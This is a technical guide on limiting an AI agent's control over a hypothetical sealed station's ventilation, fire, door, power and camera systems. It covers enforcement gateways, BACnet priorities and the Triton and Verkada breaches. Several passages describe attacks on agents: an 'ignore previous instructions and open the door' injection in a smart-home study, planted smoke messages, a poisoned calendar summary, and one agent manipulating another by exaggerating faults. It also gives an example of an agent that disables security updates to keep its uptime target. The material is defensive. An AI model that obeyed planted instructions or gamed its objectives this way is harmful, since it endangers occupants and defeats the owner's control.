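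An owner could in principle avoid the separation rule by qualifying the agent itself as safety equipment. But for components qualified on their record of past use, IEC asks for evidence of how they performed in similar conditions, including the amount of operating experience. A vendor that keeps replacing the underlying model would find it hard to supply that evidence. CISA and ASD's ACSC also warn that AI systems may not meet the safety standards that critical infrastructure requires.

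IEC 61511 is a standard for process plants and would not normally cover a research station's ventilation, but the principle applies more widely. HSE tells its inspectors to look for independence between control and safety functions wherever reasonable, even when the safety function is minor. If nobody has assessed the risk, inspectors are to treat any system that could prevent a serious injury as a safety function, which would include the removal fan at a sealed station.

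### The Triton attack

A safety system can do a separate job from a facility's other systems and still be accessible to the same people. The FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022) describes an attack in June and August 2017 on the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in the Middle East. These Schneider Electric Triconex controllers were designed to shut the plant down safely in an emergency.

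The attackers moved through the plant's IT and OT networks to the safety system. They installed malware called Triton there, which gave them complete remote control of the safety controllers. They could then have stopped the controllers from acting while the plant ran in a dangerous condition. The US government attributes the malware to a Russian state research institute.

The plant escaped partly by luck. Bugs in the malware caused a fault, several controllers detected it, and the plant automatically went into its safe state. Investigators found the malware while looking into the shutdown. According to the US Department of Justice, the fault led to two automatic emergency shutdowns. Without the bugs, the operators might have gone on believing their safety system was working.

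Each controller had a physical key switch, with a PROGRAM position for loading new logic. *Schneider Electric Triconex Tricon (Update B)* (2018), by ICS-CERT, the US government's industrial security team, explains that the malware could install its payload only with the key in that position. The staff had left it there during normal operation. If they had turned it back, the attackers' network access would not have been enough to install the payload, because the key can only be turned by hand.

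But the key protects only against new changes. CISA's *HatMan*, which analyzes the same malware under that name, found that once the malicious code was installed, an attacker could use it with the key in any position, so turning the key back would not have repaired an infected controller.

An agent given complete access would already have the route to the safety controllers that the Triton attackers had to find for themselves. A locked key switch would keep a mistaken or hijacked agent from changing the safety logic, and would stop a careless contractor too.

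The FBI recommends that owners put safety systems on isolated networks, lock the controllers in cabinets, audit the keys, and display an alarm whenever a key is in the PROGRAM position. Applications that need data from the safety system should receive it through a unidirectional gateway, which lets data out but nothing in. An agent behind such a gateway could read the state of every safety controller at the station but could not send commands back.

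### Exit doors, fire panels and spacecraft

Buildings have simpler forms of the same separation. Many exit doors have a push bar that pulls back the latch. An electromagnetic lock holds only while current flows, so a fire relay or a button beside the door can release it by cutting the current. In the hypothetical fire, a push bar on the technician's side of the corridor doors would have let her out whatever command the security system had sent, and the doors would still have kept other people out.

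Fire panels work on the same principle. Fire codes commonly require a listed panel, meaning a model that an independent laboratory has tested for the job. The panel runs fixed logic and has its own backup power. The tests don't cover a panel that accepts commands from a language model, so an owner who adds that connection can no longer fully rely on them. Rules vary by location, so the owner should ask the local fire authority before connecting anything that can write to the panel.

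Spacecraft are a closer match for a sealed station. NASA (2023) sets technical requirements for human-rating, which a spacecraft must meet before it may carry people. The crew must be able to manually override higher-level software and automation, including an automated abort or mode change, when the switch to manual control will not cause a catastrophe. They must also be able to monitor, operate and control subsystems where this is necessary for the mission or would prevent a catastrophe or an abort.

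Crew override alone would not be enough, because the crew may be asleep, injured or somewhere else. NASA therefore also expects the functions that keep the crew alive to work without help from Earth or the crew. On the invented station, this means the carbon dioxide removal unit should run on its own local controller, with manual controls that the crew can reach. If the agent stopped working overnight, the only change the crew should notice is higher energy use.

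The exception in NASA's override rule makes sense for a spacecraft during a manoeuvre, when a sudden change of control could be fatal. Needing that exception at the station would be a bad sign. If switching to manual ventilation is dangerous because nobody but the agent can run the fans, then the agent has become part of the life support system without being tested as life support. CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend that any process using AI should be able to fall back to conventional automation or manual control.

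### Letting the agent raise ventilation but not lower it

The owner can let the agent adjust the ventilation and still keep life support independent of it by giving the agent one-directional permission, which allows it to move a value towards safety but not past a fixed limit the other way. The agent can request any amount of air above a set minimum, and the local controller supplies the requested amount or the minimum, whichever is larger. The room still gets the minimum if the agent requests no air, sends invalid data or stops responding.

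For a cabin, the owner can work out the floor from the same emission rate. Once the air has settled at a steady level, the air leaving the cabin has to carry away as much carbon dioxide as the occupant adds:

minimum airflow = carbon dioxide added per hour ÷ (highest acceptable concentration − concentration of the incoming air)

If the incoming air contains 1,000 ppm of carbon dioxide and the owner wants no more than 2,500 ppm in the cabin (both figures are invented), the allowed difference in concentration is 0.0015. One person adds 0.018 cubic metres of carbon dioxide an hour, so the minimum airflow is 12 cubic metres an hour. Adding 25 percent, in case the emission estimate is too low, raises it to 15. The agent can still save energy by reducing the airflow from, say, 40 to 15 cubic metres an hour when the occupant goes to bed, but it cannot reduce it further.

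A rule that lets the agent raise values but not lower them can do the opposite of what the owner intended. Raising the fan speed supplies more air, but raising the carbon dioxide set point supplies less, because the controller waits longer before it speeds up the fan. The owner therefore has to define the permission by its effect on the room.

If several cabins share a fan, fully opening one damper may also leave too little air for the others, so the controller needs to measure the flow in every room and keep it above the minimum. During a power cut, fans running at full speed may drain the batteries that the removal unit will need later. The permission therefore also needs an upper limit, at least when the station is on battery power.

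### When more air is the dangerous direction

In a fire, extra air can feed the flames, and the ducts can carry smoke into rooms that had none. If an agent detected smoke in a bedroom and turned up the fan to clear it, it would be acting within its one-directional permission but might make things much worse.

IEC requires the specification for a safety system to identify states that are safe individually but create a hazard when they occur together, such as several relief valves discharging into the same flare. At the station, an ample air supply and a storeroom full of paper are each safe on their own, but if the paper caught fire, the air supply would feed the fire.

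The right airflow during a fire depends on where the fire is, so minimum and maximum limits on the fan can't ensure it. A fire engineer has to work out the response for each area in advance and build it into the fire panel as fixed logic. For a fire in the storeroom wing, the panel might close the supply dampers there, open the corridor's exhaust damper, and leave the other wings alone. The panel's commands must take priority over the agent's requests and the minimum ventilation limit.

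Fire safety can take priority over ventilation for a short time. By the carbon dioxide calculation, stopping all ventilation for half an hour to keep smoke out would add only 90 ppm to the station's air, or 750 ppm to the closed cabin. After a few hours the carbon dioxide matters more, because the level in the cabin would have passed 5,000 ppm if anyone were still inside.

IEC standards normally require a safety system to hold the safe state until someone resets the system. That suits a refinery, which can stay shut down for a week. At the station, the panel should keep the dampers where they are but call a crew member well before air quality becomes a problem, perhaps after an hour.

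| Situation at the invented station | What sets the airflow | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| Normal running | The local controller, never below the floor | Request more than the floor |
| The agent has failed or gone silent | The local controller, at its usual setting | Nothing |
| Smoke detected | The fire panel's fixed logic | Read the sensors and warn the crew |
| Fire out, dampers still closed | The fire panel, until a crew member resets it | Remind the crew that the air is getting worse |

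The agent shouldn't be able to start the fire sequence either, because even a false alarm would cut off the air supply to a wing and might release locked doors. Anyone who wanted to get into a laboratory could try planting a message about smoke in the agent's input.

Fixed logic can also fail, for example if the engineer overlooked a duct or a hidden defect has disabled a damper. But the logic is short enough that people can test each branch in advance, and it will respond the same way in a fire as it did in the test.

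### What the station loses by excluding the agent

An agent might well be the first to detect a problem. A conventional alarm sounds when carbon dioxide passes a threshold. An agent that also reads the fan's electric current, the pressure across the filter and the motor's temperature could perhaps predict a fan failure a day ahead. It also operates around the clock. Owners who exclude it from life support appear to give up early detection and a fast response where both are most valuable.

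Keeping life support and fire safety independent of the agent sacrifices very little detection, because the agent only needs read access to detect problems. It can use data from a unidirectional gateway to monitor every sensor in the safety system and tell the crew what it suspects. CISA and ASD's ACSC caution that operators who depend on AI may miss safety information when the AI misses it, so the crew shouldn't assume all is well when the agent reports nothing. The agent's warnings should supplement the independent alarm.

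How much speed the station loses depends on the hazard. If the removal unit fails, the crew have most of a day to respond, so the few minutes it takes to wake somebody hardly matter. If the air in a cabin is getting worse, the agent can raise the airflow itself. In a fire, the fixed logic will probably act sooner than a language model would.

The objection is a serious one when a hazard develops quickly, the fixed logic doesn't cover it, and the right response is to close something. Suppose a solvent spills in the laboratory and the ventilation starts carrying the vapour to the sleeping quarters. No vapour detector is connected to the safety system, but the agent works out what has happened from a camera image and the day's work log. It should close the supply damper at once, but it can only call the crew, who may take ten minutes to respond.

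The best remedy is to install the detector and give it a fixed response, but no owner will foresee every such case. However, an agent that can close the damper during a spill can also close it when there is none. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a real spill happens once in ten years, and that the agent checks for a spill every hour and wrongly concludes there is one once in 10,000 checks. It would close the damper by mistake about nine times for every real spill.

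Nine wrong closures in ten years might be tolerable if each were brief. Closing the cabin's damper for ten minutes adds only about 250 ppm, so an owner could let the agent do that and have the local controller reopen the damper automatically. The controller would also have to refuse another closure for the next hour or so, or the agent could keep the damper shut by closing it again each time it reopened. This narrow exception to the floor would be defensible because a mistake does harm slowly and the correction doesn't depend on the agent. A similar exception would be much harder to defend for the exit doors or the fire panel, where ten minutes can be too long.

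## Setting the agent's permissions for each control point

The agent still needs permissions for the parts of the invented station's control system other than life support and fire safety, which are reserved. "The agent may manage the heating" is too vague to be a permission because it leaves open whether the agent may set a cabin to 5 °C, or change the temperature in twenty cabins at once at 3 a.m.

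### From a list of points to a set of permissions

The owner starts by listing the control points. The control system can export their names, but the owner also needs to know which other programs write to each point, what equipment it controls, and which rooms that equipment serves. Alarm thresholds and sensor calibrations belong on the list too. Someone should then walk round the building to check the list, because contractors often change equipment without updating the records.

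Next, the owner writes down the agent's task narrowly enough to exclude some points. "Keep occupied rooms between 19 and 23 °C and use less electricity" requires control of temperatures, lights and airflow, but not door locks. The agent gets no command over a point its task doesn't need, however harmless that point looks. The owner should also write down what the agent must not do to achieve the task. ASD's ACSC and its partners give the example of an agent told to maximise a system's uptime, which disables security updates because they require restarts. The station's agent might similarly save electricity by switching off the freezers.

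The third step is to sort the points by consequence and reversibility. For each one, the owner asks what would happen if the agent held it at the worst possible value until somebody noticed, and whether the crew could then undo the damage. ASD's ACSC and its partners would also consider likelihood, but an owner will rarely have figures for how often an agent mishandles a particular valve. The owner should consider whether the effect of a command can be reversed as well as the command itself, because a crew member can switch a freezer back on in a second, but the samples inside may already have thawed.

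The owner can then grant the permissions. At the station, the 400 commandable points might fall into four groups. (The groups and all the limits below are invented.)

| Group | Points | What the agent may do | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life safety | 90 | Read only | Carbon dioxide removal, fire dampers, exit-door releases, alarm thresholds |
| Doors and power | 110 | Request a command, which a crew member approves or refuses | Laboratory lock, freezer circuit |
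| Comfort | 160 | Command within limits | Temperatures, lighting, extra airflow |
| Maintenance | 40 | Command during a set period | Filter test, sensor calibration |

These groups don't match the subsystems. For example, the circuit breaker for the removal fan belongs with life safety rather than power. Airflow appears in two groups because the agent cannot change a room's minimum but has one-directional permission to request more.

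ASD's ACSC and its partners say that system designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need human approval. Otherwise the agent could decide that unlocking the laboratory doesn't need approval.

The agent should have access to maintenance functions only during a job, because they are dangerous at other times. Calibrating a carbon dioxide sensor, for example, changes every later reading, so the agent should be able to do it only while a technician is there with a reference instrument. The technician might open that one function for two hours. The agencies recommend temporary credentials that expire when the job is complete, so nobody has to remember to close the function.

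### Six kinds of limit

Permission to command a comfort setting "within limits" can include any of the following.

| Limit | Example at the invented station | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Range | Cabin temperature stays between 18 and 24 °C | A cabin too cold to sleep in |
| Rate of change | Cabin temperature setting moves by at most 1 °C in 30 minutes | Large swings that strain the heating |
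| Duration | Extra fan speed ends after two hours | A forgotten command that runs for weeks |
| Time of day | Corridor lights dim only from 23:00 to 06:00 | People working in poor light |
| Simultaneous changes | At most four heaters start within five minutes | An overloaded circuit |
| Conditions on other points | Workshop lights go off only if the door is closed and nobody has moved for 30 minutes | Darkness around someone using a tool |

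Small mistakes in wording can make a limit useless. Suppose the owner allows the agent to reduce a fan's speed by up to 10 percent of its current value. After ten reductions of 10 percent, the fan is running at about 35 percent of its original speed, and the agent has obeyed the rule every time. A limit on the size of each change therefore needs a fixed minimum for the setting as well.

A duration limit has to specify what happens when the time runs out, usually a return to the normal schedule. A condition needs a rule for missing data. If the workshop's motion sensor is offline, the agent should have to leave the lights on, because missing data can easily be mistaken for an empty room. Even a working sensor may miss someone who is sitting still, so the workshop might also need a light that the agent cannot switch off.

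### When permitted commands are harmful together

Microsoft's *Least privilege for AI agents* (2026) observes that agents chain actions across systems without any one person approving each step. Limits on individual control points can fail to prevent harm caused by the combined actions.

The station's laboratory has one fan that supplies air and another that extracts it through a filter. Normally the supply is 240 cubic metres an hour and the extraction is 300. The difference of 60 comes into the laboratory from the corridor, and this inward flow keeps fumes from leaving it. The owner lets the agent set the supply from 200 to 290 and the extraction from 250 to 350. If the agent changes either one while the other stays at its normal setting, air still flows inwards.

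One afternoon the laboratory is warm, so the agent raises the supply to 290. An hour later it reduces the extraction to 260 to save electricity. Both commands are within their ranges, but the supply now exceeds the extraction by 30 cubic metres an hour, and laboratory air flows out into the corridor.

The owner could prevent this with narrower ranges, such as a maximum supply of 240 and a minimum extraction of 280. But the agent could then never raise supply above 240 to cool the room, even if it raised extraction enough to keep the room safe. A better option is a combined limit that requires extraction to exceed supply by at least 40 cubic metres an hour before and after every change. The agent could still raise supply to 290 and extraction to 350, provided it raised extraction first. If it tried to raise supply first, the limit would block the command because the difference would fall to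 10. The check should use measured airflow, because an extraction fan with a blocked filter may move much less air than the agent requested.

The hazard analysis has to identify the combinations that need such limits, because the list of points doesn't show that the laboratory depends on the difference between two fans.

### Least autonomy

*A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) offers a more formal way to look for permissions that are risky in combination. Least privilege concerns what one identity can access, and least autonomy extends this to what that identity could bring about through the other agents it can influence. Parisel still considers least privilege necessary.

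His method places an organisation's resources in a tree, much like an organisation chart, and measures how far apart two actions are:

distance = sensitivity × 2^−(2 × depth + 1)

Depth is the level at which the two branches meet, counting the top of the tree as zero, and sensitivity is a multiplier between 1 and 2. Actions whose branches meet only at the top are at least 1/2 apart, and each further level that they share divides the distance by four. (Two actions on the same resource have a distance of zero.)

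One agent may be able to influence another if it can write something that the other reads, or if the two can exchange messages. Parisel treats messaging as two-way even when one agent only delegates work to the other, since the reply could contain a prompt injection. He counts the influence when the distance between the agents' actions reaches a threshold that the owner chooses. A system then satisfies least autonomy if it meets three conditions:

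- The actions available to each agent, including those of agents it can influence, stay within a maximum distance of one another.
- The owner has explicitly authorised every link through which one agent influences another.
- No influence runs in either direction between an agent that approves access and the agent that receives it, and none connects areas that the owner wants to keep separate.

Suppose the station has a maintenance agent that writes fault reports and a second agent that reads them and decides whether to open maintenance functions. The maintenance agent has no permission to open anything, so a review of its permissions would find nothing wrong. But it can get the second agent to open a function by exaggerating a fault. Parisel calls this decision manipulation, and his third condition would catch it if the influence between the two agents met the threshold.

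The method would not catch the laboratory problem, because the two fans serve the same room and the distance between them in the tree would be small. Parisel acknowledges that his model leaves out time, long sequences of actions and physical safety. He also demonstrates it only on a made-up company, so its accuracy in a real organisation is unknown. For a facility with several agents, it seems most useful as a check on who can influence whom.

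Least autonomy is easy to confuse with "least agency", a term from the Open Web Application Security Project's 2026 list of risks for agentic applications. NHIMG's *Least Agency* defines the term as giving an agent only the autonomy its task needs, for example by restricting its tools and how far ahead it may act. It adds that usage is still evolving. The station's approval requirement for doors is an example of least agency and would make sense even with only one agent.

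### Priority levels in BACnet

An agent may give a valid command to a fan that an operator is also trying to control. BACnet, a protocol that many building controllers use to exchange readings and commands, resolves such conflicts by assigning priorities to commands. OPC Foundation's *Command Prioritization* gives the example of a schedule, a facility manager and a service technician that must all be able to control the same object.

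For each value that supports priorities, the controller keeps 16 slots, numbered from 1 (highest priority) to 16 (lowest). It carries out the command in the highest-priority filled slot. Beckhoff's *Command prioritization* lists level 1 for manual life safety, 2 for automatic life safety, 5 for critical equipment, 6 for minimum on and off times, and 8 for a human operator. A sender withdraws a command by writing NULL, an empty value, to its slot. If all slots are empty, the controller uses a preset default.

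An owner who puts the agent at level 14 therefore keeps it below both the operators and the life-safety logic. A workshop fan at the station might go through the following sequence in one night.

| Event | Filled slots | Fan speed |
|---|---|---|
| No commands are active | None | 50% (default) |
| 22:00: the agent saves energy | Level 14: 30% | 30% |
| 23:00: an operator clears some fumes | Level 8: 90%; level 14: 30% | 90% |
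| 23:10: the agent requests less air | Level 8: 90%; level 14: 20% | 90% |
| 02:00: the operator releases the fan | Level 14: 20% | 20% |

In the last row, the agent's request had no effect at 23:10 but stayed in its slot and took effect nearly three hours later. By then, conditions may have changed and the agent may have stopped working. Something other than the agent should clear the slot when a request expires or an operator takes over.

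The owner has to check how the building already uses the levels. Level 16 is a poor choice for the agent because BACnet uses it for any command sent without a level, so the agent and another program could keep overwriting each other's commands. Level 14 may not work everywhere. Siemens' *Lighting Control* assigns levels 9 to 12 to automatic modes, so an agent at level 14 could not change a lamp that one of those modes was controlling. Johnson Controls' *Command Priority Levels* (2022) uses level 7 for delays on heavy equipment, whereas Beckhoff leaves that level free.

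Priorities are a poor substitute for permissions because they don't cover every value. According to Chipkin's *Changing the BACnet Present Value*, a BACnet device can write to any writable property on another device, and if the property has no priority slots, each new command replaces the last. Physical outputs always have slots, but the manufacturer decides whether other values, which can include temperature settings, have them. The owner can check by looking for a property called Priority_Array on the object.

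The sender also chooses the priority level, so a faulty or hijacked agent could try to write at level 1. Siemens' *Command Priorities and Priority Arrays* describes management software that limits which levels each user may command. The agent needs a similar restriction, enforced by software that checks its commands before they reach the controllers.

### Cameras need their own permissions

The station's 60 cameras are not among the 400 points, and "camera access" could mean several permissions. An agent that only needs to know whether a wing is empty can use a count of people from the camera software, without seeing any images. Live view reveals who is there and what they are doing. Recordings reveal much more, including when each person sleeps and whom they visit.

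An agent that can move a camera can create a blind spot, even if it turns the camera for a good reason. An agent that can change the retention period can delete footage without using a delete command. If it shortens the period from 30 days to two to free storage, it destroys four weeks of footage. Lengthening the period can harm privacy.

At the station, the owner might give the agent people counts at all times, live video of the corridors during an alarm, and recordings only on request, for a named camera and a stated hour. The agent could turn a camera to a few preset positions, and the camera would return automatically after five minutes. The agent could not change how long footage is kept or delete it. ASD's ACSC and its partners advise organisations to hold any request to delete logs until a person has reviewed it, and footage should have the same protection.

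### The Verkada breach

In March 2021, attackers broke into Verkada, a security camera company whose customers view their footage online. Verkada's *Summary* explains that its support staff used a server to fix customers' problems, such as by adjusting the exposure on cameras with dark pictures. Someone had misconfigured the server and left it accessible from the internet. The attackers found an administrator's credentials there and used them to log in to the support website.

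One login gave access to more than 150,000 live cameras, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalty Judgment, and Other Equitable Relief* (2024). The complaint describes an intruder watching patients in psychiatric hospitals, children at play and prisoners in their cells. Adjusting the exposure on one customer's camera does not require such broad access.

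The same login also gave the attackers other powers. Cloudflare was one of the affected customers, and its *About the March 8 & 9, 2021 Verkada camera hack* records unauthorised access to its cameras from 14:51 UTC on 8 March. That night the intruders ran a command on a camera in San Francisco, then downloaded archived video from its front door and elevator. Verkada learned of the breach at about 18:00 on 9 March, some 27 hours after the first access, and according to the complaint, only when a news outlet asked for comment.

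Verkada's own investigation found that the attackers used only a small part of this access. Verkada counted 97 affected customers and at most 4,530 cameras that the attackers might have viewed through the support website, about 3 percent of those they could reach. They opened 87 video archives and sent commands to 25 cameras, but Verkada found no evidence that they had deleted or altered footage. The complaint alleges that the intruder also took password hashes (scrambled versions of customers' passwords), whereas Verkada found no evidence of access to the place where it stored them.

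The low number of cameras viewed is not very reassuring, because a person can watch only a few at a time, while software could work through many thousands. No AI agent took part in the Verkada breach, but an agent with the same login would have had the same access, and so would anyone who misled it.

The complaint alleges that Verkada could have prevented or limited the breach with well-known, low-cost measures, including least privilege, and that a consultancy had warned the company about its administrator privileges the month before. Verkada settled without admitting or denying the allegations. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalty Judgment, and Other Equitable Relief* (2024) requires the company to run a security programme for 20 years, limit each employee's and contractor's access to what the job needs, and review that access regularly.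 An outside assessor must check the programme every two years. Verkada paid no fine for the breach. Its $2.95 million penalty was for unlawful marketing emails, according to the FTC, the US consumer protection agency.

### Buildings with tens of thousands of points

Writing permissions by hand may be impractical for a large building. Climate Control News' *Adding AI layer to BMS* (2026), a report on the building software company R-Zero, describes large buildings as having tens of thousands of points, with inconsistent names, incomplete descriptions and years of undocumented changes. At five minutes per point, one engineer would need 2,500 hours to set permissions for 30,000 points, which is more than a year of full-time work.

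The agent has no permission by default, so the owner needs to examine only the points the agent's task requires. The owner can also group similar points and write one rule for each group. For example, a thousand office lights can share the same range, hours and conditions.

But grouping depends on good records, and Climate Control News describes records that are often bad. A fan labelled as serving a storeroom may now serve a bedroom because somebody moved a wall. Parisel also warns that classifying resources by broad type can hide differences between individual ones.

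The owner can test a group by commanding some of its points and watching what moves. But if an engineer checks 60 randomly chosen points and finds no mistakes, up to about 5 percent of the group could still be wrong, or 100 points in a group of 2,000. That error rate is probably acceptable for office lights but not for dampers or electrical circuits that might affect life safety, so an engineer has to check those individually.

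AI could speed up the sorting. R-Zero uses AI to interpret building data and reports that one recent installation went from setup to a whole-building analysis within an hour. An owner could have an engineer check such output as a draft, but should not let the agent approve its own groups. ASD's ACSC and its partners would prohibit agents from changing their own privileges, which an agent would be doing if it moved a damper from "life safety" to "comfort".

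Grouping therefore solves most of the scale problem in a building with decent records. The owner of an old building with poor records may have to begin with a single floor.

### Emergencies

Tight permissions may also stop the agent from helping when help is most urgent. Suppose the station's main power fails at night. Its batteries hold 60 kilowatt-hours and the equipment draws 30 kilowatts, so they will last two hours. The agent could extend this to five hours by shutting off power to the empty workshops, which would cut the load to 12 kilowatts. But power circuits are in the request-only group, so the agent needs approval from the crew, who are asleep.

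The owner could write an emergency grant in advance that lets the agent switch off any of 25 listed circuits without asking during the 30 minutes after the main supply fails. The list leaves out life support, and the grant doesn't let the agent switch anything on.

As with the fire sequence, the agent should not be able to trigger the grant itself. The signal should come from something like a relay on the main supply or a button that a crew member presses. Only a person should be able to extend the grant. When it expires, the circuits should stay off until a crew member restores them, because they could overload the batteries if they all came back on at once.

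If the crew took 20 minutes to wake up and approve the same changes, the batteries would last about four and a half hours instead of five. An owner might decide that half an hour of battery life doesn't justify the extra permission. The case for granting it would be stronger if the crew were likely to take an hour or more, or if the batteries were smaller.

Emergency grants are therefore most useful when waiting for a person would be harmful but the right response varies too much for fixed logic. There may be fairly few such cases. ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend temporary credentials for high-impact actions and expiry times on delegated authority, but they present no evidence on how well these measures work in an emergency. An owner who relies on a grant should rehearse it, including what happens when it expires too early.

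A grant also doesn't help in an emergency that nobody foresaw. As with the solvent spill, the agent can then only call the crew, and the owner has to weigh the harm from that delay against the mistakes that broader permissions would allow.

Some emergencies justify reducing the agent's permissions. In a fire, the station could suspend all 160 comfort permissions until a crew member restores them, since people don't need the agent to adjust the lighting while they escape. The agencies recommend a similar automatic restriction when an agent behaves unexpectedly.

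## Enforcing the permissions outside the AI model

A permission table has no effect unless a program enforces it. At the invented station, a command gateway between the agent and the controllers checks each command against the table and blocks any that are forbidden. The gateway runs on a separate machine, where the agent cannot change it.

### Why an instruction is not a permission

Copying the permission table into the agent's prompt and telling the agent to obey it, instead of using the gateway, would not guarantee compliance. The agent would probably comply nearly all the time, but work orders, logs and text typed by visitors also influence the model's output, and the same prompt can produce different outputs on different runs.

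Christodorescu and colleagues point out that training a model never to do something gives only a statistical guarantee, which depends on the inputs the model receives. They compare this with a processor's ability to block data from running as code, which many security measures rely on, and ask whether anyone could build those measures on a block that worked only some of the time.

Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, tested a model that its developers had fine-tuned to resist planted instructions. The model ran a smart home where the owner could open the front door and guests had only limited permissions. The researchers took the owner's harmless request to read out the guests' messages and added an attacker's text telling the agent to ignore its previous instructions and open the door. They report that the attack was still highly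 feasible.

With a real permission, a program outside the model refuses any forbidden command, whatever the model outputs. Instructions that state the agent's limits are still worth writing, because the agent will send fewer commands that fail. But the owner should plan for the agent to ignore its instructions occasionally.

### One command from the agent to the fan

Suppose the station's laboratory is warm and the agent wants to raise the air supply from 240 to 280 cubic metres an hour. The permissions allow a supply between 200 and 290, provided that extraction exceeds it by at least 40. (These figures and the readings below are invented.)

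1. The gateway checks who sent the command. The credential belongs to the comfort agent and is valid for another 20 minutes.
2. The gateway checks the permissions. The comfort agent may set this fan, and 280 is within the range.
3. The gateway checks the current state of the plant. Measured extraction is 335, which is 55 more than the requested supply, and the fire panel reports no smoke.
4. The local controller applies its interlock, which prevents the supply fan from running whenever supply exceeds extraction. The interlock allows the change.
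5. The controller speeds up the fan.
6. A minute later, the gateway reads the measured supply. It is 278, so the gateway records the command as carried out. If the flow were still 240, the gateway would withdraw the command and alert a technician.

The readings in step 3 must come from the controllers. If the agent includes the extraction reading in its request, a mistaken agent will supply the wrong reading, and the command will pass.

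Steps 3 and 4 are both useful because the gateway checks the airflow only when a command arrives, whereas the interlock is always active. If the extraction filter clogs an hour after a command, the agent may not have sent another one for the gateway to check. The interlock also applies when a technician changes the fan speed at the controller.

Step 6 is easy to neglect. In *Agent-authored deposition recipes for X-ray multilayer mirrors*, Penkov, Fu and colleagues (2026) connected an agent to a laboratory coating machine whose software acknowledged each command before carrying it out, so the acknowledgement gave no information about the result. The software accepted one wrongly formatted command to a power supply but discarded it without an error or a log entry, and the sender believed the supply was on when it was off. The abort command also returned long before the machine was safe, because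 the shutdown took about 30 seconds.

A lost connection causes a similar problem, since the sender can't tell whether the machine received the command. After reconnecting, the software that Penkov and colleagues used repeats only requests to read data, because repeating a command could, for example, toggle a valve twice. A facility's gateway should read the fan's state before anyone resends the command.

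The gateway also needs commands in a form it can check, such as "Set laboratory supply to 280." An agent that operates the supervisory screen with a mouse sends only click positions, which don't identify the fan. Christodorescu and colleagues describe the same difficulty with agents that use web browsers. One system they discuss, ceLLMate, ignores the clicks and checks the messages that the browser sends to the website. The equivalent in a building is to check the messages sent to the controllers.

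### The agent's identity

Under a zero trust approach to security, a system keeps checking identity, context and risk instead of trusting anyone who is already on the network. The system's designers assume that an attacker has already got in. *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology*, which CISA published with four other US government bodies in April 2026, explains how to apply this approach to OT. The guide covers OT in general rather than AI agents, but much of its advice applies to agents too.

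The government bodies warn that applying IT methods wholesale to OT is "neither reasonable nor feasible". Most OT networks operate without authentication or encryption, and even scanning the network may take an old device offline. A typical fan controller therefore can't verify whether a command came from the agent, an operator or an intruder. The gateway has to make this check instead, and the agent must have no way to reach the controller except through the gateway.

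CISA recommends adding external protection to old devices that have none built in, for instance by sending their messages through an encrypted tunnel. Newer protocols such as BACnet/SC, the secure version of BACnet, have built-in protection, though installers often disable such features to simplify the work. For time-sensitive operations, CISA considers digital signatures generally safer than full encryption, because an expired certificate won't halt operations if the messages are still readable.

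ASD's ACSC and its partners want each agent to have its own cryptographic keys and to prove its identity before every privileged command. The owner keeps a register of authorised agents, and the system refuses any agent or key that isn't on it. If several agents share one permanent key, anyone who steals it can act as any of them, and the owner can't cancel one agent's access without cutting off the rest.

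Temporary credentials limit what someone who steals them can do. CISA notes that operators already use temporary access to restrict equipment vendors to agreed maintenance periods. But expiry can also interrupt legitimate work. In one of Penkov and colleagues' runs, the agent's process stopped because its login credentials had expired. The coating machine kept running safely because it already had the complete recipe. CISA advises designing each part of the network to keep running without outside connections, so the station's controllers should be able to finish a change, or return to their normal schedule, without further instructions from the agent.

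Checking permissions at every command, known as complete mediation, also lets the crew withdraw a permission immediately. ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend a central service that decides on each request separately.

CISA calls emergency access "non-negotiable", because strict controls must not lock out the people who run the plant. It suggests break-glass accounts, which are short-lived, closely audited emergency logins. The station's crew should be able to use one even when the gateway has failed, and the agent should not have access to the passwords.

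The owner also has to control changes to the gateway's rules. CISA advises putting changes to access policies through the same formal process as changes to the plant, including engineering and safety reviews. This is slow but sensible for the laboratory, because reducing the required airflow difference from 40 to 20 changes how well the room contains fumes, even though it might look like just a software setting.

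### Separate roles for reading and acting

ASD's ACSC and its partners also recommend dividing an agent's work into roles such as "Reader" and "Actuator". At the station, the Reader would see work orders, emails and camera images but could not send commands. The Actuator could send commands to the gateway but would never see the outside text.

Whether this helps depends on what the Reader passes on. If it writes a free-text summary, the summary can include a planted instruction, as happened when Gemini's calendar agent reported to its central model. The Reader should instead fill in a form with fixed fields. For a work order to close the damper in room 12 before a filter change, the form would hold a room number, an action from a short list and a time, with no field for an added instruction such as "and unlock the laboratory".

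A planted instruction might still lead the Reader to enter room 14 instead of room 12, so the gateway has to check the Actuator's commands as strictly as any others. The form can also leave out important conditions, such as "unless someone is still working in there", which then never reach the Actuator. The Reader should send any work order that doesn't fit the form to a crew member.

### Sending data out without letting the agent in

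According to CISA, OT networks already send data mostly outward. A data diode, the hardware form of a unidirectional gateway, can enforce that direction. The station's controllers could send copies of all 1,200 readings through a diode to a server outside the control network, where the agent would read them. Someone who hijacked the agent would then have no connection into the control network to exploit.

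A diode suits the station's 90 life-safety points, which the agent may only read, but its heating and lighting requests have to enter the control network. The owner could have the agent leave these requests on the outside server and have the gateway, which sits inside the control network, collect them every ten seconds. A firewall could then block every connection that starts outside.

Someone who took over the agent could still leave harmful requests on the server, but could not log in to a controller or explore the network. The delay of up to ten seconds hardly matters for heating. This arrangement is weaker than a diode because a malformed request might exploit a bug in the gateway. The gateway should therefore accept only short requests in a fixed format.

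### Research designs for checking an agent's actions

Researchers have built several systems that check an agent's actions before they take effect. Most of their tests involved software tasks, such as handling messages or payments, rather than controlling physical equipment.

*Progent* (2025) describes a wrapper around an agent's tools that checks each call against rules that allow or forbid it. The rules can depend on the details of the call, so an owner could let the agent set temperatures only between 18 and 24 °C. They can also specify what happens when the wrapper blocks a call. The owner can write the rules by hand, or a language model can derive them from the user's request and update them as the agent receives results.

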